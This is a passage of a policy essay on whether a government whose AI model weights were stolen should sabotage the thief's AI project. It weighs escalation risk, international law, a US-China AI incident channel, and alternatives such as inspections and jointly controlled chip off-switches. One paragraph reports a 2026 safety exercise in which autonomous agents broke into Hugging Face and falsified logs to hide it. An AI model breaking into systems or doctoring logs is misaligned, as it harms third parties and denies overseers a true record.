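The timing of an intrusion could also lead a thief to misread its purpose. An intruder needs much the same access to spy on a network, to disable a stolen model or to cripple the network at the start of a war. In his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan explains that a state that breaks into a rival's networks for its own protection looks as if it is preparing to attack. If a Chinese security team found American hackers in a data centre during a quiet month, it might just remove them. If it found them during a standoff over Taiwan,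 China's leaders might conclude that war was days away.

Missiles make this problem more dangerous because early-warning systems can detect a launch but can't identify the warhead. In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile fired from a submarine, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crew had not received the message. In the following decade the US Congress declined to pay for conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, partly because Russia might mistake them for nuclear ones.

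An American government attacking a thief's data centres could use aircraft and cruise missiles instead of ballistic missiles, but some of these can also carry nuclear weapons. Under its published nuclear policy, Russia may use nuclear weapons if it has reliable warning of a ballistic missile attack on its territory. In 2024 Russia extended this to massive attacks by aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise gives little protection if its leaders believe the incoming missiles are nuclear.

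### Pressure to act first

A government may attack mainly because it fears being attacked. Suppose it expects to lose 20 units if it strikes first, 50 if its rival does, and nothing if both hold back. It does better by striking first if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to attack. If it would lose 80 when its rival strikes first, that threshold drops to 25 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

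In a contest over AI, a state can lose its chance to strike a rival even if no one attacks it. The rival may move its chips underground, or a routine software update may lock out the state's hackers. Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold War, when each superpower could wait because its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A state has no such assurance if one good attack could ruin its AI project. A nuclear-armed state that had stolen model weights would still have its missiles after such an attack, however, so it would fear more for its AI project than for its survival, unless it thought its survival depended on the project.

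The best evidence on the pressure to escalate comes from a war game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Teams managed a simulated nuclear crisis. Some had secret access to the rival's nuclear command systems, and some knew that their own systems had a weakness. Fear of the weakness gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but the vulnerability did encourage them to let lower commanders or machines decide on a launch. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because secret access encouraged teams to campaign more aggressively against the rival's nuclear forces.

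If real leaders behave similarly, a victim with excellent access to the thief's systems may be more likely to escalate than one that feels vulnerable. A stolen model that was good at hacking could give the thief the same confidence to escalate.

### Cutting safety work to catch up

Sabotage could also make an AI accident more likely. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a state in a race gives up some safety for speed, and a project that has just lost half its chips has more catching up to do. Suppose the project used 80 units of compute for research and 20 for testing its models for dangerous behaviour. After the attack, it would have 40 units for research if it kept the same balance, or 50 if it stopped all testing. Its managers might be tempted to stop testing to gain those ten units, though they would then know much less about what they were building.

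Supporters of MAIM hope that a delay will give everyone more time for safety research. That is plausible if the attack leads to negotiations, or if it damages the project so badly that hurrying is pointless. But a thief that expects to recover within months and fears another attack has more reason to hurry.

A rushed project could then cause an incident abroad. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a 2026 case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If a thief's agents did this to an American company a week after the United States sabotaged the thief's data centre, few people in Washington would believe it was an accident.

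### Do cyber operations rarely escalate?

Most research on cyber conflict is less alarming. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, 2019) argues that hacking is a poor way to escalate a conflict. A state that wants to retaliate may not have a suitable operation ready. If it does, the effects are uncertain and often modest, and using it may mean giving up valuable access or intelligence. The state could respond with conventional weapons instead, but cyberattacks seldom do enough harm to make leaders want to.

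Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested the last point on the American public in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). Their survey experiments described attacks on the United States and varied the means of attack. People were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they judged it about as serious as an attack by other means. The method itself seemed to act as a "firebreak", or barrier to escalation.

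Professionals have shown similar caution. Schneider also studied six war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016 for officers and government experts. In five of them, players used cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, and they hesitated to respond even to severe cyberattacks. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled an air strike at the last moment, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. The cyber option probably helped keep that crisis small.

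Sabotage is more likely to escalate if it kills people. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure. The cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people, more because of anger than fear. The experiment was about terrorists, but the public might feel the same about a foreign government that accidentally shut down a hospital.

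Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Some accompanied wars that were happening anyway, but none is known to have started one. This also suggests that the risk of war is low, but 272 operations are too few to show that it is as low as a cautious government would need. If each operation had a 1.1 percent chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no wars in 272 operations (0.989^272). In the earlier example that weighed a delay against a war, an attack was worthwhile only if the risk was below 0.5 percent.

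The 272 operations are also an unrepresentative sample. Many were espionage or minor disruption, and governments may have kept them mild because they feared a strong response. If so, we can infer little from their restraint about an operation meant to wreck a rival's most important technology project.

Borghard and Lonergan's explanation would be weakest in that case, because they expect restraint on the grounds that cyberattacks usually do limited harm. If the leaders of the country that stole the weights believe that the first country to automate AI research will dominate the rest, they could see a two-month delay as worse than the loss of a naval base. No one in the survey experiments or war games was asked to imagine that a cyberattack had ended their country's independence. AI may also weaken the first two reasons on the list by making operations quicker to prepare and more powerful.

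Mazarr would doubt that many leaders will face such a moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. On that view, a single outage would rarely seem to decide a country's fate. But he accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality, and a government that had just lost its best data centre might see the loss as decisive.

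A cyber operation against an ordinary stolen copy of a model would probably not lead to war if it killed nobody. The evidence is much less reassuring about an attack on a project that both governments believe will decide who wins the AI race.

### What the law allows

International law has no general ban on espionage. States spy on each other and punish each other's spies under domestic criminal law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding guide by experts invited by NATO's cyber defence centre, sets out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. It concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the way a state does it might be. For example, an intruder who broke the developer's servers while copying the weights could violate international law by causing that damage.

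Governments disagree about whether a state violates international law merely by breaking into computers in another country. The African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by one state to computers on another's territory is unlawful, and France has held a similarly strict view since 2019. Britain has said since 2018 that there is no specific rule of sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervening in another state's internal affairs. The Pentagon's top lawyer took a similar position to Britain's in 2020. The United States would therefore find it awkward to argue that copying a file from an American company broke international law, since its own agencies rely on being free to do such things abroad.

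The country whose model weights were stolen could point to a 2015 commitment by President Obama and President Xi that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. But that commitment was political, and it wouldn't cover a theft for an intelligence agency.

A victim can always respond with acts that are unfriendly but legal, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. To go further, it would usually need to show that the theft was a wrongful act. It could then take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that the law permits in response to someone else's violation. Under the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a countermeasure must aim to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm, be proportionate to the injury, and involve no threat or use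 of force. It should also be reversible as far as possible. The victim normally has to demand compliance and offer negotiations first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

Temporarily cutting a data centre's connections until the thief deleted its copies of the weights might meet these conditions. Destroying the chips as punishment would violate them. Secret sabotage also fits them badly, because a thief that blames a faulty cooling system has no reason to delete anything. Britain and the United States say that a state need not always give warning before a covert cyber countermeasure, but they accept that its purpose must be to make the other state comply with international law again. If the victim sabotages the wrong state, it breaks the law itself.

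A government can plead necessity even if the other state has committed no wrongful act, but its action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It might invoke necessity to shut down a stolen model that someone was about to use to make a pathogen, but could hardly do so just because a competitor had caught up.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Bombing a data centre is clearly a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual* assesses a cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. Its first edition treats Stuxnet as a use of force but records disagreement about whether it was an armed attack. Erasing the weights on a thief's computers without damaging the hardware is harder to classify. France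 and the Netherlands have said that some operations without physical damage could count as force, while other governments are more cautious or have not taken a position.

The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, which justify self-defence. The United States disagrees and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If a state that stole model weights adopted the American view, it could claim a right to answer a cyberattack like Stuxnet with missile strikes, provided the strikes were necessary and proportionate.

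No state has publicly argued that copying a file is an armed attack. A missile strike in response to a theft alone would therefore almost certainly be illegal, and it would give the thief a right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, which could cover striking a stolen model that is about to cripple a power grid. Few accept it against a rival that is only growing stronger, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

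Even announcing such a strike as a red line could be unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. Governments often make such threats anyway, and a legal opinion would probably not stop a president who believed the country's survival was at stake. The law matters more to the allies whose bases the victim needs, the officials who must sign the orders, and moderates in the thief's government who would rather not retaliate.

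### Keeping an attack limited

Remote data centres would make an attack less deadly, as proponents of MAIM hope, but the thief chooses where to put its own. It has good reason to run the stolen model at many small sites in ordinary commercial buildings. If it does, a physical attack would endanger far more people than an attack on a single complex in the desert.

"Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, also recommends stating in advance what would trigger sabotage. If a thief's data centre then failed, the thief would have an explanation other than war. But it would also know whom to blame, so stated thresholds don't suit a government that wants its sabotage to look like an accident.

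Starting with mild steps gives both sides time to negotiate, but a long campaign of small attacks may be riskier than it looks. If each operation has a 1 percent chance of leading to a wider conflict, 30 independent operations have a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99^30). A government may also feel that it has to use something stronger after several mild steps fail. Mild steps are safest when the government would be content to stop after one, for instance because it needs only a short outage to change its encryption.

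### The US-China channel for AI incidents

During a crisis, the two governments also need a way to talk. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement defines an incident. The White House did not say when the channel would start or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

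Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, mostly discussed accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the task. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an AI accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting nuclear command systems should be reported to both leaders quickly.

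The channel would be most useful if one side's agents escaped and the other side might take this for an attack. An early warning, with enough technical detail to help stop the agents, would be hard to fake and would help both countries. The channel would be less useful after secret sabotage. A government that had disabled a data centre would deny it, but so would an innocent one, so the other side could learn little from a denial. If the victim of the theft was willing to admit the sabotage, it could use the channel to explain what it had done and say that nothing more was coming. It could also use the channel beforehand to demand that the thief delete the weights and to offer talks, as the law on countermeasures normally requires.

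There is a precedent for using a hotline to make an accusation. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration reportedly used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. It is unclear whether the warning changed anything.

Progress since September has been slow. Within days of the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being established, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.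 A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was scheduled for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. It would also do little about the misunderstandings described above, because a human can order a retaliatory strike after misreading an outage. In the VOA article,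 Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or widen a war are still lacking.

A channel is also useful only if both sides keep using it. American and Chinese officers hold regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. These talks stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. China might also stop using the AI channel if Washington publicly accused it of stealing a model.

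Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. A victim that used the channel to report a theft might reveal how it had found out, and the thief could then block that method of detection before stealing another model.

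## Which other strategies compete with sabotage?

Instead of sabotaging the rival's AI project, a government whose model has been stolen could try to make the theft matter less. *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (Chessen, 2026) describes seven basic strategies for the approach to superintelligence, including deterrence, a moratorium and all-out acceleration. Chessen argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions, so a government that commits too early or too late loses options it may need.

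### Riding out the rival's advances

A country that can withstand whatever the thief does with the stolen copy has little need to destroy it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, above all a war with China, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

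In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), the two researchers compare the race to shooting the rapids, where staying afloat is a large part of the task and governments have limited control over where the river takes them. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country that could "ride out" an attack didn't have to respond immediately. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack would disarm it. By the late 1960s both had a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani defines in an 80,000 Hours interview as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Leaders could then wait for better information in a crisis.

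Riding out a theft would mean preparing for what the stolen model can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can use the original to find the same flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and power companies, then help to fix them. This works however many copies the thief has hidden, and it carries almost no risk of war. It also protects against other attackers, including any that get the weights from the thief.

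Resilience may have economic benefits too. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries which cope well with AI accidents could eventually do better than the country that develops AI fastest, because small advantages compound. For example, an economy that grows by 4 percent a year instead of 3 because it suffers fewer accidents will be about a fifth larger after 20 years.

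But defences take time to build, while a thief can use the stolen model within days. A software company may fix a flaw in a week, but a water company may need years to replace old control equipment. Some dangers are also much harder to defend against than others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons, for instance, seem much easier to make than to stop.

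Frelinger and Mueller expect AI to advance unevenly and over a longer period than many people imagine. If a thief could automate AI research and gain a decisive strategic advantage within months, a tougher power grid wouldn't save the victim. Riding out a theft also does little to discourage the next one, unless resilience includes better protection of the victim's own weights.

### Promising not to attack

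Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to dominate. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about foreign AI projects, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centres by hardening, hiding and dispersing them.

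Mazarr believes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on a first strike being possible. Under his proposal, a country that attacked an AI project would do limited damage and could expect some kind of retaliation. A thief that felt safe from attack would have less reason to rush, hide its work or cut safety testing.

Mazarr accepts that promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the two countries don't trust each other enough. A theft would reduce that trust further, and a president might struggle to explain why the thief deserved a guarantee. The thief might not even have broken the agreement, since a promise not to attack AI projects doesn't cover spying on them. Mazarr's proposal itself calls for a lot of intelligence work.

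It would also be hard to check whether anyone was keeping such a promise. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's ordinary work, even when little is at stake, and much of that work looks like spying.

Delaney doubts that any promise would hold once one country had a decisive advantage. As a possible remedy, he mentions writing the promise into the rules that American models follow. The models would refuse to help topple other governments and would block anyone from building a successor without the same rule. A thief would be unusually well placed to check whether the models had the rule, because it could test the stolen copy. But the test would cover only that version, and the thief could train the rule out of its own copy while the victim's models remained bound by it.

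The effect of reassurance depends on what the thief wants. CNAS (2026) concluded in August that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. If that is right, China might use a stolen model mainly for industry and espionage, and a promise not to attack could help keep its use focused on those purposes. The promise would have less effect on leaders who had already decided to race.

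### Red lines around chips

MIRI prefers an international agreement that prevents dangerous AI to a standoff between countries building it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that governments first create an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if they decide to. They would later use it to halt frontier work, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that continuing was safe.

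MIRI's essay on MAIM suggests setting red lines early in AI development, at the production of AI chips or the assembly of large amounts of compute. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips, record where they went and visit any site that held more than an agreed number. A country would cross such a line long before it had superintelligence, so a government that suspected cheating would have time to ask questions before considering an attack.

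*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under this plan. For a standoff based on threats of sabotage, it rates the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control as medium. The two researchers who made these judgements favour a halt, though they acknowledge that it would be hard to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

Stolen weights would make it harder to choose a limit on chips, because the thief can run the model without training it. Suppose an agreement aimed to prevent only the largest training runs and allowed up to 100,000 chips per site. A thief using eight chips per copy could legally run 12,500 copies at one site. A limit of 1,000 chips would reduce that to 125, but it would affect far more ordinary businesses and require many more inspections.

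Such an agreement may also arrive too late. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI risk, told an interviewer that a treaty is unrealistic because the Senate would have to approve it. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they expect the two presidents to negotiate a halt only after an AI disaster has killed many people. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist.

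### Outrunning the stolen copy

The victim could instead build better models so quickly that the stolen one soon matters less. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and fears that an authoritarian state would use it for conquest. He also thinks every month of lead makes AI safer, because developers in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution.

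Racing ahead requires no access to the thief's computers and breaks no law. The developer was going to build its next model anyway. If the thief's own models trail by nine months and it only runs the stolen copy, the gap returns to nine months without extra effort by the developer.

Regaining a lead is much harder if the thief can build on the stolen model. Suppose the theft leaves the thief two months behind the victim, and the thief then advances at the frontier's normal pace. To restore a nine-month lead within a year, the victim would have to make 19 months of normal progress in 12 months. It would need to work almost 60 percent faster than normal, with much less time for safety testing.

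A second theft could undo all of this. Aschenbrenner himself writes that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. Without better security, the victim would be paying to develop the thief's next model as well as its own. Under MAIM, rivals would also be expected to sabotage a country that races ahead, and the thief would have a stolen model to help it do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a government-run American race as carrying a high risk of both war and losing control of AI.

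### When holding back is stable

Most of these strategies need at least some restraint from both countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when a country would do better by accelerating. Two equally matched countries each choose either to accelerate or to hold back and manage the risks. One will reach AGI first and gain A. The other gains a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology.

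If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the greater danger of accidents, misuse and war.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. If both hold back, each can expect 60 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20). A country that accelerates alone can expect 80 minus c (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − c). The table shows what one country can expect when the shared cost is low and when it is high.

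| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although they could have had 60. When the cost is 30, each does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a race, and the countries need some way to reassure each other that both will hold back. In general, restraint is stable only if

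(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains from its better chance of coming first, before accounting for the danger. In this example it is 20.

Easy theft could make restraint more stable in this model, because losing the race is less bad if the loser can steal the winner's AI. Raising B from 20 to 60 halves the gain from accelerating alone, from 20 to 10, so countries can hold back at any cost above 10. Good security has the opposite effect, because it makes winning more valuable. However, the model assumes that the countries start level and agree about the dangers, and neither may be true of a victim and a thief.

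Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. In the simplest version, each country sticks to its choice until AGI arrives, and earns something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C what a country earns per round if both hold back, and F what it earns if it alone accelerates. Restraint is stable if

C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

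With the low cost of 10, the last bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, holding back has to earn a country about 1.1 more per year than accelerating would. The extra could come from its existing AI causing fewer accidents. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn 10 more per year, so restraint gets harder as AGI approaches.

Countries can also punish each other for accelerating. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat can work while AGI seems far away, as long as each country benefits more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from a race. The threat does little to deter a country that expects AGI next month.

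Tobias Sytsma and Moon add secret cheating in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In their model, each country first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat covertly. They find that fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but that deterring a country that cheats to come first requires detection. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying, so they recommend licences, audits and compute registers, and even technical help for a rival that struggles to introduce them.

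Punishment loses force as AGI gets close, so one proposal is to also link a country's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand. For instance, countries could promise each other a share of the profits from AGI, which a cheater would lose. But a country with a decisive advantage could break that promise too.

In Philip Root's RAND model, both countries choose sabotage, but cooperation to stop AI from spreading could become possible once dangers such as misuse and loss of control have accumulated. A victim and a state thief might then at least agree to keep the weights away from everyone else. None of these models predicts what governments will do, since nobody knows the real payoffs, but they suggest that an agreement is easiest to reach before the thief is close to automating AI research.

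### Open to sabotage but closed to theft

Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain open to observation and attack, but developers have to keep foreign states out to prevent theft. Delaney recognises this conflict and suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not adopt level 5, the strongest of RAND's five security levels. RAND intends level 3 to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 to stop most routine operations by capable states, and level 5 to stop most of their top-priority operations.

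With weaker security, rivals can see how far a project has got, so they are less likely to act on a rumour. They can also disrupt it with a cyberattack. If level 5 security prevented cyberattacks, a frightened government might use missiles instead.

An obvious objection to weak security is that it invites theft. A spy who can examine a model closely enough to judge its abilities may be able to copy it, and a saboteur who can alter the weights can probably read them too. Delaney's point that theft can remove a laggard's reason to attack might reassure a leader who fears a first strike, but not one who fears what the thief will do with the model.

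*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a standoff would need security strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That is roughly level 3 or 4 on RAND's scale. AI may be narrowing that range by giving small groups abilities that once required a state, as the cheap break-in at OpenAI suggests. A developer also can't reserve a weakness for China, because Russia or North Korea might find it.

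Delaney's advice matters less once a theft has happened. The victim has good reason to improve its security, and the thief decides how open its own project will be. A leader might leave its data centres exposed to reassure its rivals, but a thief that expects retaliation will protect its own. Even if the victim weakened its defences, the thief's data centres might be vulnerable only to missiles.

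A developer could, however, protect its model weights very strongly against theft while leaving its data centre more open to sabotage, because an attacker can cut the power or cooling without reading any files. One way to protect the weights is to limit how fast data leaves the building. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 1,000-gigabyte file would take nearly four months to get out, though a data centre serving many customers would need a higher limit.

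A power cut usually delays an AI project by only hours or days, which is a problem for MAIM. Cyberattacks that might do more lasting damage, such as subtle changes to code or training data, require access that would also help someone steal the weights. If a developer closed off this access, its weights would be safer, but a rival that wanted to cause a long delay would have to rely mainly on physical attack.

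### Inspections and shared off-switches

Inspections could let rivals observe a project without giving them enough access to steal from it. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because measuring a warhead can reveal its design. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international specialists developed equipment to examine a closed container and show only whether its contents met agreed criteria. The governments never put it into routine use.

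Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed something comparable for AI in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that identifies them without revealing them. The developer would also record how it trained the model. Inspectors could later repeat a sample of the training steps on a computer that both sides trusted and check that the fingerprints matched. RAND similarly recommends investing in hardware that can prove compliance without exposing secrets.

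A thief could be reluctant to accept such inspections, since a fingerprint that matched the original weights would prove the theft. The thief could avoid a match by training the copy slightly, which would change its fingerprint. Inspectors might be able to tell training from inference, but they would find it harder to tell customer service from AI research. They might also miss a few servers in an undeclared building.

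A jointly controlled off-switch would go further, by giving each government a way to stop the other's project without hackers or missiles. Large data centres could use chips that need a new licence every month, signed by both governments. If either refused to sign, the chips would stop working when the licence ran out. The American Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 are a partial precedent, because a British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a launch, so either country could prevent one.

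Since the switch would not need to read the weights, developers could protect them at level 5 without making their projects impossible to stop. This is the most promising way to guard against theft while keeping projects vulnerable to sabotage, but it would require great trust in the chips. China and the United States would each suspect a hidden weakness in the other's designs. A thief who could steal frontier weights might also be able to forge licences.

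Either government could also misuse the switch, for example by threatening to shut down the other's AI industry during a trade dispute, though the threat of retaliation might discourage both. Limiting the scheme to sites used for frontier research would protect ordinary customers, but inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody was doing such research elsewhere. If licences were monthly, a government that objected would wait two weeks on average for the current one to expire. Daily licences would shorten the wait, but a brief failure of the licensing system could then stop every data centre it covered.

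Other strategies would put more control of AI under international authority. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* extends MAIM by building on earlier proposals for centralised international control of AI. Shared control could reduce the fear that one country would dominate, but it would be hardest to agree on after a theft, because the victim would have to share authority with the government that had just stolen its model weights.

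A shared off-switch would also not stop a thief from running the stolen model on chips the thief already owned. Countries replace AI chips every few years as better ones appear, so a scheme that began with new chips could eventually cover most of the world's compute.
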